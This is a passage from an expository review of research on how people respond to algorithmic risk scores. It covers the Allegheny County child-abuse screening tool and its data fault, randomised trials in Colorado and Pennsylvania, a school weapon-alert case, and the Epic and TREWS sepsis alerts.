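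Smith would also have had reason to doubt the alert if anyone had given her the figures. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police. This implies that fewer than one in 2,500 of the original detections warranted calling the police. The pupils' lawsuit goes too far in describing more than 99% of the alerts as false, because some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. Showing staff such a number is dangerous if they take it as the real chance that a pupil is armed.

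Omnilert says its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review. The district also defends the initial process. County councilman Julian Jones said officials had shown him cases in which the system helped prevent bad outcomes. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software considers objects, not race or gender. That reasoning doesn't rule out more frequent mistakes with darker-skinned pupils or bias among the people involved. Allen's grandfather has asked whether the principal would have called the police on white pupils.

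The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing the texts with Omnilert's app, and training staff and police twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained administrators. Earlier training may have been thin, since the district could produce no attendance logs for it. *Omnilert Litigation*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the pupils, proposes sending cancellations automatically to the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. This seems more reliable than training alone, because it doesn't depend on a frightened principal noticing a text. In the lawsuit, filed on 17 November 2026, the pupils ask the court to bar the county and its schools from using the system until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts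 and passing on cancellations.

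## The child-abuse hotline score in Allegheny County

Staff on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a model's risk score alongside the caller's account and the family's records. They have more to check the score against than the principal in Baltimore County, who had a picture on a phone and little else. For two and a half years, many of the scores were wrong and nobody on the hotline knew, which gave researchers an unusually good opportunity to study how staff respond to incorrect scores.

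### From the call to the decision

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million people. When a teacher, doctor or relative reports suspected child abuse, state law requires the county to investigate. Most reports concern neglect, and for these, staff can either "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family's home, or screen it out. The score can affect only these discretionary reports, which made up 85% of the referrals studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

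A call screener takes 25 to 35 minutes to hear the report, look up everyone in the household and write up the case. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), and a supervisor makes the final decision. Before the tool was introduced in August 2016, screeners had the same records but little guidance on using them. They investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones, according to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

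For each child in the household, the tool estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses past referrals, birth records, court and jail records, and contact with other county services, but not race. It then converts the estimate to a rank from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the family. A score of 20 puts a child in the top 5% for estimated risk, but it doesn't show how likely removal is.

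The Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". The model is trained on removals, which are a narrower outcome than harm and are also official decisions, so the score reflects whatever leads courts to remove children as well as what endangers them.

The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The county began using version 3 in July 2019, and it was still the latest version when Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote in 2026. The county says it still uses the tool.

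If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. Only a supervisor can override this flag, and in the early years supervisors overrode between a quarter and a third of them, depending on the study. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is to screen the report out, though staff can investigate anyway without special approval. Investigators never see the score.

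### Two and a half years of wrong scores

From the tool's launch until February 2019, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model could score a family with several past referrals as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) treated the fault as a natural experiment, comparing the score each screener had seen with the score the model gave on corrected data. A later version extended the analysis.

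The counts in the later version show that the fault affected most referrals, although Rittenhouse and colleagues say it affected only a small fraction. Of 10,946 referrals between August 2016 and December 2017, only 22% showed the right score, while 53% showed a score that was too low and 24% a score that was too high. Most of the errors were small, but the effect on flags was larger. The high-risk flag should have appeared on 2,849 referrals and appeared on only 891.

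Staff did not simply follow the number on the screen. They investigated families with the same shown score at different rates, depending on the correct score. Among cases with a shown score of 11 to 15, the 2020 version found that staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They also investigated around 30% of the cases with the lowest shown scores.

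Those extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among the families investigated in that 11 to 15 band, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Investigators don't see the scores, so their decisions are a fairly independent check on the screeners' judgement, but only for the families whom screeners chose for investigation.

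The experiment is good evidence that screeners used information other than the score, but weaker evidence that they can recognise a bad score. They didn't know about the fault. When a family's score was too low, it was typically because the tool had failed to count the family's history, which the screener could read in the county's records. A screener who ignored the score entirely would have produced much the same pattern.

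But staff did change their decisions when the county introduced the tool. In the later version, the share of referrals they investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those whose correct score warranted a high-risk flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. The total number of investigations changed less, probably because the county investigates about as many families as it has staff for.

The reverse mistake, wrongly flagging a family as high-risk, was rare. The 2020 version reported that staff investigated 57% of such cases, compared with 66% of all flagged cases, and cited this as evidence that they resisted false flags. The later version counted only 41 such referrals. After adjusting for the type of allegation and other differences, it found that a false flag, if anything, made an investigation more likely, and that these investigations led to services less often. That hints at automation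 bias, but 41 referrals are too few to settle the question. Staff were clearly good at catching families whom the tool had scored too low, but it is still unclear how well they resist false flags, which they need a supervisor's approval to dismiss.

The researchers suggest that access to the original records mattered most. Many screeners had also learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read those records. The tool did not explain its scores. Explanations might have exposed the fault, or they might have led screeners to think they didn't need to look further.

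### Newer staff follow the score more closely

If these screeners were protected because they had learned the job without a score, the protection would disappear as they left. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) tested this in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* by grouping 76 screeners by experience. Eleven senior screeners had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived, 16 junior screeners had started afterwards, and 49 were temporary or occasional staff. The groups saw families with similar scores, averaging about 13.

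Senior screeners recommended investigation more often than less experienced screeners at every score, even after the researchers adjusted for the details of the case. The less experienced screeners' decisions followed the score more closely. But the study found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for the fault. Newer staff also investigated more often when the score shown was too low, which suggests that access to the records matters more than experience working without a score.

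The study doesn't show which group made better decisions. Senior screeners may know something that the score leaves out, or they may send investigators to too many homes. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced staff, and the score might not capture that complexity. Whatever the reason, if an agency has high turnover, its decisions may follow the score more closely as senior staff leave, without anyone choosing that policy.

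The county's 2024 summary describes interview research in which some screeners felt pressured to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They didn't know which data it used, and some reran it with slightly different details to find out what changed the score.

### Whether decisions improved

The county commissioned two Stanford researchers to evaluate the tool. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children referred before the county introduced the tool with about 34,000 referred after. The researchers counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. They counted a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time.

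By this measure, decisions to investigate became more accurate, but part of the gain faded, and it faded faster for Black children. Decisions to screen out may have become slightly less accurate. The tool did not reduce the workload. The share of children whom staff investigated had been falling, but it stopped falling.

One of the main reasons for buying the tool was to make screeners more consistent with one another, but the evaluation found no significant change in consistency. It compared only 11 screeners, too few to detect a modest effect. Rittenhouse and colleagues later compared 29 screeners over a longer period and found that the gap between how often each one investigated Black and white families varied much less from screener to screener after 2016. This result is weaker than it looks, because some screeners had handled as few as 20 referrals in one of the periods, and a gap calculated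 from so few is mostly chance.

A further difficulty with all these comparisons is that the county changed other rules when it introduced the tool. For example, it had required staff to visit the home before screening out a family with a child under seven, and it lowered that age to four. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince tried to allow for the changes, but they describe their results as the effect of the tool "and associated policies".

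Rittenhouse and colleagues measured something closer to a child's safety: how often staff screened out a referral and a court then removed a child within six months. These apparent misses fell from 15.0 to 11.7 per 1,000 referrals of white children and from 30.2 to 27.0 per 1,000 referrals of Black children. The share of referrals that led to an investigation but no removal also fell slightly overall, though it rose among the highest-scoring families. Some of those families may have received useful help.

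This is the best evidence that the tool improved decisions, but it is a before-and-after comparison and has no unaffected comparison group for the missed cases. None of the Allegheny studies measured injuries to children, though a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado did.

### Who narrowed the racial gap

About 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, but more than half of the referrals involve a Black child. Two groups of researchers have studied how the tool affected this disparity, and their main findings seem to contradict each other. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool reduced racial gaps in workers' decisions, while Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, conclude that workers reduced the racial gaps in the tool's decisions.

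Both can be true, because the two papers compare staff who use the tool with different baselines. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with staff before the tool was introduced, while Cheng and colleagues compared them with a hypothetical county that investigates every family scoring 15 or more and nobody else. Allegheny has never worked that way, and Rittenhouse and colleagues call that second comparison purely theoretical. But it does address a worry among the tool's critics that a county short of money might one day base the decision on the score alone.

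Better data from the county on which children and cases to count revealed errors in Cheng and colleagues' original figures. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the full analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table shows their corrected figures alongside results from the other two studies.

| Study | Who decides | Black children investigated | White or other children investigated | Gap (points) |
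|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| | Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| | Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later version | Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| | Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| | Tool alone, same number of investigations | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Staff before the tool | – | – | 10.9 |
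| | Staff with the tool | – | – | 7.6 |

There is good evidence that staff produce a smaller racial gap than the tool would alone. The later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* held the number of investigations constant and found a gap of 15 points for the tool, compared with 9 for staff. Without that adjustment, the comparison is open to the objection that the imaginary county would investigate far more families, about 59% of Black and white children compared with the 47% whom staff investigated.

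Staff seem to have judged each case on more than the score, but the smaller racial gap doesn't show that they deliberately corrected for race. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022), a summary of the research by one of its authors, quotes a screener who checked a family's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The screener said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The tool uses parents' court and jail records, so discounting an old sentence can reduce the gap without anyone thinking about race.

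The figures also don't show that staff are more accurate than the tool. Cheng and colleagues originally found that the tool alone would have been right more often, by 4.5 percentage points. On the corrected data, staff were right more often by 2 points, and the researchers now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. They also argue that the comparison is unfair to staff, who aren't trying to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years.

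The tool could narrow the racial gap in staff decisions even though its scores have a large gap of their own. Before the tool, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, staff were about 6 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black family than a white family with the same score and a similar report. Following the score more closely narrows that difference, because staff then treat families with equal scores more alike. But it also widens the overall gap, because Black children more often have high scores. The net effect depends on how closely staff follow the score. These studies can't settle whether the difference in scores reflects real danger or Black families' more frequent contact with the agencies whose records feed the model.

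The studies disagree about whether the gap narrowed after 2016. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that it shrank by 3.3 points, or 31%, while the other two studies found little or no change. This is probably partly because the other studies' data began in January 2015, while Rittenhouse and colleagues went back to 2010. They acknowledge that the gap was unusually small in the spring of 2016, just before the launch, so a study that gives more weight to those months will find less improvement. In their yearly figures, the overall gap fell when the tool was introduced and then widened again, but not to its earlier size.

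Rittenhouse and colleagues have a stronger case for the families with the highest scores, where the gap fell by 6 points, or 65%, and the drop lasted. (The county's 2024 summary gives 83%, from an earlier draft.) In the later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the estimates for similar families are in the same direction but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the racial gap in removals within three months roughly halved. They checked this against abuse reports, which the county must always investigate, whatever the score. The result was similar, at 1.7 points, but significant only at the 10% level.

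They argue that the high-risk default caused much of the drop in the gap by taking some discretion away from staff. The fault makes this harder to believe for the early years. It hid about two thirds of the high-risk flags up to the end of 2017, yet staff investigated families with a missing flag about as often as those with a visible one, and the gap among high-scoring families had already dropped in 2016. Most of the hidden cases still had fairly high scores, so the score alone may have been enough. The tool may also have made screeners pay more attention to a family's history. If the default wasn't the main cause, another county could copy it and not get the same result.

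Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county and have an interest in a data analytics company. They disclose these ties, which are a reason to want other researchers to replicate the result. Differences in period and method, rather than these ties, explain much of the disagreement.

### The commercial tools that other agencies dropped

Illinois and Los Angeles County abandoned commercial prediction tools after brief trials. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to high error rates and a "black box" design that outsiders couldn't inspect. Allegheny County kept its tool even though, in its early years, it showed the wrong score on more than three quarters of referrals, so errors alone can't explain why the other tools were dropped.

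Secrecy may explain more. Allegheny published the list of variables in its first model, admitted the fault and gave its data to outside researchers, including critical ones. This let others measure the harm done by the wrong scores, and let the county correct the researchers when they miscounted. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model has little except the model's mistakes to judge it by. Los Angeles County later began to introduce a new model, built by the team behind Allegheny's.

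## Randomised trials of risk scores in child protection

The Allegheny studies couldn't fully separate the effect of the score from that of the county's other new rules. Randomised trials avoid that problem, and researchers have run them in Colorado and Pennsylvania and followed the children afterwards. In Colorado, children whose scores staff could see seem to have had fewer hospital visits for injuries, even though staff were no more likely to investigate high-scoring families. In Pennsylvania, staff who saw the scores did more for the highest-scoring children, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

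### Fewer injuries in a Colorado county

Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2026) tested a risk score in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers reviewed the new reports of abuse and neglect. Each team had to agree whether to send an investigator to the family. The county investigated about 30% of reports.

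Like Allegheny's, the score ranked children from 1 to 20 by their chance of removal from home. It drew mostly on the household's past contact with child protection and used nothing from the new report. After someone read the report aloud, a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. It displayed scores for about half of the households, chosen at random, and none for the rest. Households stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. The trial covered 4,681 children. Staff could ignore the tool, but they recorded a score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

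The researchers then counted the children's visits to any hospital in the state, starting 30 days after the report to exclude medical checks that the investigation had prompted. The table shows the six kinds of visit they had chosen in advance as signs of possible maltreatment. One visit can count as more than one kind.

| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children, no score | Change with the score | 95% confidence interval |
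|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −6.9 | −15.3 to 1.5 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 | −7.1 to 0.3 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 | −4.9 to 1.7 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 | −6.9 to 0.1 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.2 to 0.2 |
| Doctor recorded maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 to 0.5 |

All six measures fell, but none of the falls is statistically significant at the 5% level. Injury visits fell by 21% (p = 0.068), and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 43% to a rise of 2%. (An earlier draft gave 29%.) When the researchers averaged the six measures into one index of harm, it fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant (p = 0.046). They had not specified the index in advance, though several other ways of combining the measures gave similar results. The weakest result was for a count of visits of any of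 these kinds, which fell by 13% (p = 0.10).

Much of the gain came from a few children in serious trouble. The share of children in the worst 1% on the harm index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, or around 20 fewer children. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and a result that depends on 20 children could easily look different in a second trial. Some supporting evidence comes from the 11% of children who should have had a visible score but whose score was temporarily unavailable when staff tried to open it. They fared no better than the children without scores. Hospital visits overall didn't fall significantly, so families probably hadn't just stopped seeking care. The benefit is more likely real than not, but its size is very uncertain.

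The effects by race are even less certain, because only 170 of the children were Black. Among children with below-median scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children when staff could not see the score, and about equally likely when they could. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, and siblings share one decision, so a few families could have produced much of the difference. Across all scores, investigations of Black children fell by an estimated 13 percentage points when staff could see the score, but this estimate is imprecise.

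The score also seemed to narrow gaps in harm between racial, ethnic, sex and income groups by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in how they used a statistics command.

### The same number of visits to different families

In Colorado, using a risk score didn't lead to investigations of more high-scoring families, which is the obvious way for a score to help. When the score wasn't used, high-scoring families were about as likely to be investigated as low-scoring ones, and using it barely changed this. The total number of investigations didn't rise either.

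Teams had good reasons not to follow the score. State law requires an investigation when a report clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low score, and doesn't allow one when the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect, however long the family's history. In the previous year, the county had also already investigated 30% of the children with the highest scores, and another visit might have added little.

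The teams seem to have changed which families they chose among those with similar scores. Suppose 100 children have the same high score, 20 of them are in danger, and staff investigate 30 of the 100. If staff choose no better than chance, they will reach about six of the children in danger. If the score somehow helps them choose better, they might reach 12. Staff investigate 30 of the 100 in both cases, so their decisions match the score no more closely in the second case, but they reach twice as many children in danger.

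The trial data fit this account. Among children with a score of 20 whom staff decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff couldn't see the score and about 0.1 above when they could (p = 0.07). Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. That rise is statistically significant and comes from child protection records rather than hospital records, which makes it harder to attribute the lower harm to chance.

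It is less clear how the score could have helped staff choose when they didn't follow it. Grimon and Mills think that because the tool summed up a family's history, teams could spend less effort piecing together old records and more on what was new in the report. The teams' notes are some evidence for this. When teams had the score, their notes were 4.3 percentage points more likely to contain words about timing, such as "new" or "prior" (p = 0.039), and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059). The reduction in harm was also concentrated in difficult cases, where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

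This explanation is plausible but not well established. The tool listed a score for every child in the family, which could lead a note-taker to mention siblings without anyone thinking harder about them. A model that used the topics in the notes to predict whether a team had seen a score did only slightly better than chance (0.55, where 0.5 is chance). Children in difficult cases came to more harm to begin with, so any improvement in decisions would probably be largest there. Seeing any number may also have reminded staff to think about family history. A trial could test this by giving some teams a written reminder instead of a score, and if the reminder worked as well, agencies wouldn't need the model.

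### The comparison with an algorithm deciding alone

The law ruled out a trial group in which the algorithm made the decisions, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened in one. They took the children whose scores staff hadn't seen and applied a hypothetical rule of investigating the 30% with the highest scores. Where staff had made the decision the rule required, the outcome was already known. Where staff had investigated a child who fell outside the rule, the researchers assumed the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the algorithm. For children who would have been investigated only under the rule, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation.

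Staff with the score did slightly better than this best case for the algorithm under assumptions the researchers consider realistic, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence on harm to children is therefore only suggestive support for the paper's claim that people and the algorithm together do better than either alone. The evidence on fairness is firmer. Following the rule would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without the score, with no sign that this would have made these children safer.

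### More help for the highest-risk children in Pennsylvania

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. The supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny received a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but little changed for lower-risk children. Later maltreatment referrals fell.

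The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size or margin of error. It also reports no evidence that the score widened racial disparities, which is reassuring only if the trial was large enough to detect a meaningful increase.

A fall in later referrals may mean less maltreatment, but it could also have other causes. A referral happens only when somebody notices a problem and reports it. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents, so there is less to report about the parents, whether or not the child is better off. The extra placements may therefore directly explain some of the fall. Services probably increase referrals, because they bring families into contact with more professionals who have a duty to report abuse. A fall in referrals among families who received services and kept their children would be much better evidence that the children were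 safer.

The Colorado trial gives another reason for caution. Injury visits fell by 21%, but later referrals fell by only 5%, which is indistinguishable from no change. Referrals from the police, whose reports investigators often confirm, fell by 12.5% (p = 0.20), while referrals from school staff rose by 7.6% (p = 0.47). Both changes could easily be chance. Grimon and Mills conclude that referrals are a noisy measure of how children are doing. Hospital records would help settle the matter in Northampton. But foster care is a drastic step, and an unnecessary placement can hurt a child in ways that neither injury visits nor referrals would show.

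### How staff talk about a score

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. The county had recently introduced a similar tool and was running its own randomised trial, so only some teams could see the scores. Those teams were supposed to reach a provisional decision before looking at the score. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams saw the score before they deliberated, so it had more chance to affect their discussion.

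When a score matched the team's decision, staff noted it and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. One staff member said that a low score "sounds about right".

Staff found mid-range scores of little use. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another described such scores as "useless". This was partly because a 12 on a scale of 1 to 20 looks like an even chance, when few children with that score are removed from home. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, a score of 15 meant only a 14% chance of removal, while a 20 meant 48%. The screens in both counties displayed these percentages, but staff talked only about the score.

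Staff discussed scores longest when the scores surprised them, and they mostly used that time to argue that the tool was wrong. Some of their reasons were good. In one case, they thought the score was too high because it counted old allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight. In others, a social worker was already helping the family. But staff were also guessing about how the model worked. They expected parents' criminal records to raise scores, although the model didn't use those records, and some admitted they hadn't read the training materials.

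Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because it lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one member uncomfortable enough to alert the colleagues handling that case. In both cases, the score prompted staff to reconsider something they already knew, much as Grimon and Mills propose.

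The researchers also found no statistical link between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), but this is weak evidence because there were so few reports. The data are compatible with each extra point raising the odds of an investigation by 6% or lowering them by 9%, and either would make a large difference across the full scale. The transcripts are more persuasive, though they come from the tool's early days and from staff who knew researchers were recording them.

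In the county's randomised trial, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, staff who were given risk scores were slightly more likely than other staff to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to investigate low-risk ones. The trial was too small to show whether the scores reduced harm to children.

Haim and Vaithianathan found nearly the reverse in the western county where only morning teams could see the score. When teams used the score, they investigated fewer low-risk families and no more high-risk ones. In the fullest analysis, the investigation rate was about 9 percentage points lower for both low-risk and medium-risk families, and about 2 points lower for families at either end of the scale. They also report a shift of low-risk cases away from formal investigation, which was 16 points in the simplest comparison but only about one point after they adjusted for the supervisor,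 the date and the details of the case.

After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of their cases and afternoon teams 37%. The researchers could not check whether the teams had differed before because the timestamps were unreliable, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial provides. Still, three counties with very similar tools had three different patterns, which suggests that local routines matter a great deal.

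*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper that uses national data from 2010 to 2023, is more pessimistic about those routines. It argues that staff under time pressure come to accept the score by default and stop analysing cases themselves. After agencies adopted such tools, the number of investigations didn't rise, and the share that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. But national records of decisions can't show what staff were thinking. The Douglas County transcripts show hardly any deference, and in the Colorado trial investigators found more injuries with the score, which is hard to reconcile with worse decisions. Deference could still develop over several years as experienced staff leave, and neither study ran long enough to detect that.

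### Benefit without compliance

The scores probably helped in different ways in the two trials because staff had different decisions to make. The Colorado teams decided only whether to send an investigator, and they had limited room to send more. They also had the new report, which the model lacked and which often mattered more than the family's history. They could hardly do more for every high-scoring child, but they could choose better which of those children to investigate. In Northampton, the score went to supervisors deciding which cases needed more scrutiny, which could lead to services or foster care. These supervisors could respond to a high score by doing more, and the extra help went to the cases with the highest scores.

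The Colorado result also shows why agreement with a score is a poor measure of its value. An agency that tracked how often staff investigated high-scoring families would have seen almost no change and might have dropped a tool that was preventing injuries. In Douglas County, an agency using the same measure would have credited the score with decisions that staff had made before they looked at it.

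Agreement between staff and the score matters because agencies can require it. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies consider presuming an investigation for every high-risk family unless the team explains why not. This is a stronger push, like the default that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied in Allegheny. Haim and Vaithianathan point out that the score predicts removals better than staff decisions do, but a child's chance of removal doesn't show how much a visit would help. In the Colorado trial, once teams could see the scores, the highest-scoring children they didn't investigate came to only slightly more harm than average. Forcing teams to investigate those children would have taken many visits and probably prevented little harm. The case for a default is stronger where staff leave high-scoring children in danger even after seeing the score. An agency can check for this by following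 what happens to the children it doesn't investigate.

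## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The early signs resemble those of many milder illnesses, so doctors can miss sepsis until the damage is advanced. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. A sepsis alert has therefore probably lost most of its value if a doctor leaves it until the next morning, whereas a child protection team can discuss a score at its next morning meeting.

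### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes the electronic records software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it added a sepsis model to the software, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. The model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test covering 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

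By these figures, about 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, and doctors were already treating many of them. An alert is most useful when doctors have failed to treat sepsis promptly, which was true of only 183 of the 6,971 patients with alerts, or one in 38.

The model did badly partly because of how Epic defined the start of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the training data marked it as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to recognise patients doctors are already worried about. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites a later evaluation in which the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when the researchers used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

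Epic disputed the 2021 results, saying the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). But other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled external tests of the first model and found an accuracy of 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic replied, in a statement quoted by Vaidya, that most of the studies in the review had tested its older models.

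That reply has some merit, because the second version, released in 2022, is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. Accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

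The new model still produces many false alerts. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, hospitals would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model would catch about 42% of all cases there.

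The ratio of false to true alerts depends on how researchers count them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version silently in three Boston-area hospitals, without tuning it. They found six false alerts for every true one when they took each patient's highest score, and 24 when they checked the scores hour by hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

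### The Johns Hopkins system

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) and introduced it in five hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington, starting in 2018. It marks a patient with an icon in the records software and doesn't interrupt the doctor with a pop-up. Clicking the icon opens a page that shows why the alert appeared and prompts the doctor to say whether the patient has sepsis now.

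Over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and flagged 31,591. It flagged 8,033 (82%) of the 9,805 encounters in which the patient had sepsis. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. By contrast, staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to Mirugwe.

| System and setting | Encounters with sepsis | Encounters flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
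|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 7% | 18% | 33% | 12% |
| Epic version 2, Boston area, 2024 | 3.3% | 14% | 62% | 14.5% |
| TREWS, five hospitals, 2018–20 | 2.1% | 6.7% | 82% | 25% |

TREWS looks much better than the other two, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The studies defined sepsis differently, and the Michigan researchers gave the Epic model no credit for alerts that came after a doctor had intervened. The 82% for TREWS includes some patients who already had an antibiotic order when the alert appeared.

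A high response rate also doesn't mean the responses were right. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 10,644 of the patients they evaluated, but when the researchers later checked the records, only about half of those patients met the study's definition of sepsis. Some of the other half may have received antibiotics they didn't need. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't measure this.

### Whether prompt responses helped

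Patients with sepsis got antibiotics sooner when a clinician responded promptly to the TREWS alert. When a clinician evaluated the alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.12 hours shorter than when nobody did. When the clinician also confirmed sepsis, it was 1.85 hours shorter than for all other patients.

Clinicians may respond fastest to the patients they already suspect are ill. For example, a doctor might be about to order antibiotics for a woman with a high fever and falling blood pressure when the alert appears, and confirm it. Another doctor might dismiss the alert for a man who has sepsis but no fever. The woman would get antibiotics hours before the man, but she would have received them just as early without TREWS.

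To deal with this, the researchers left out patients who already had an antibiotic order and adjusted for the patient's age, symptoms and severity of illness, the time of day, how busy the unit was and the clinician's experience with TREWS. But records don't capture everything that makes a doctor worry, such as grey skin or a frightened relative.

Their other findings suggest that the smaller estimate is more trustworthy. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert when a patient with sepsis lacked the typical symptoms, so confirmation depended on how obvious the case was. Whether they evaluated the alert at all had little to do with symptoms and depended more on who the clinician was and where they worked. Prior suspicion of sepsis is therefore less likely to explain the 1.12 hours, although a doctor with time to fill in an evaluation probably also has time to order antibiotics.

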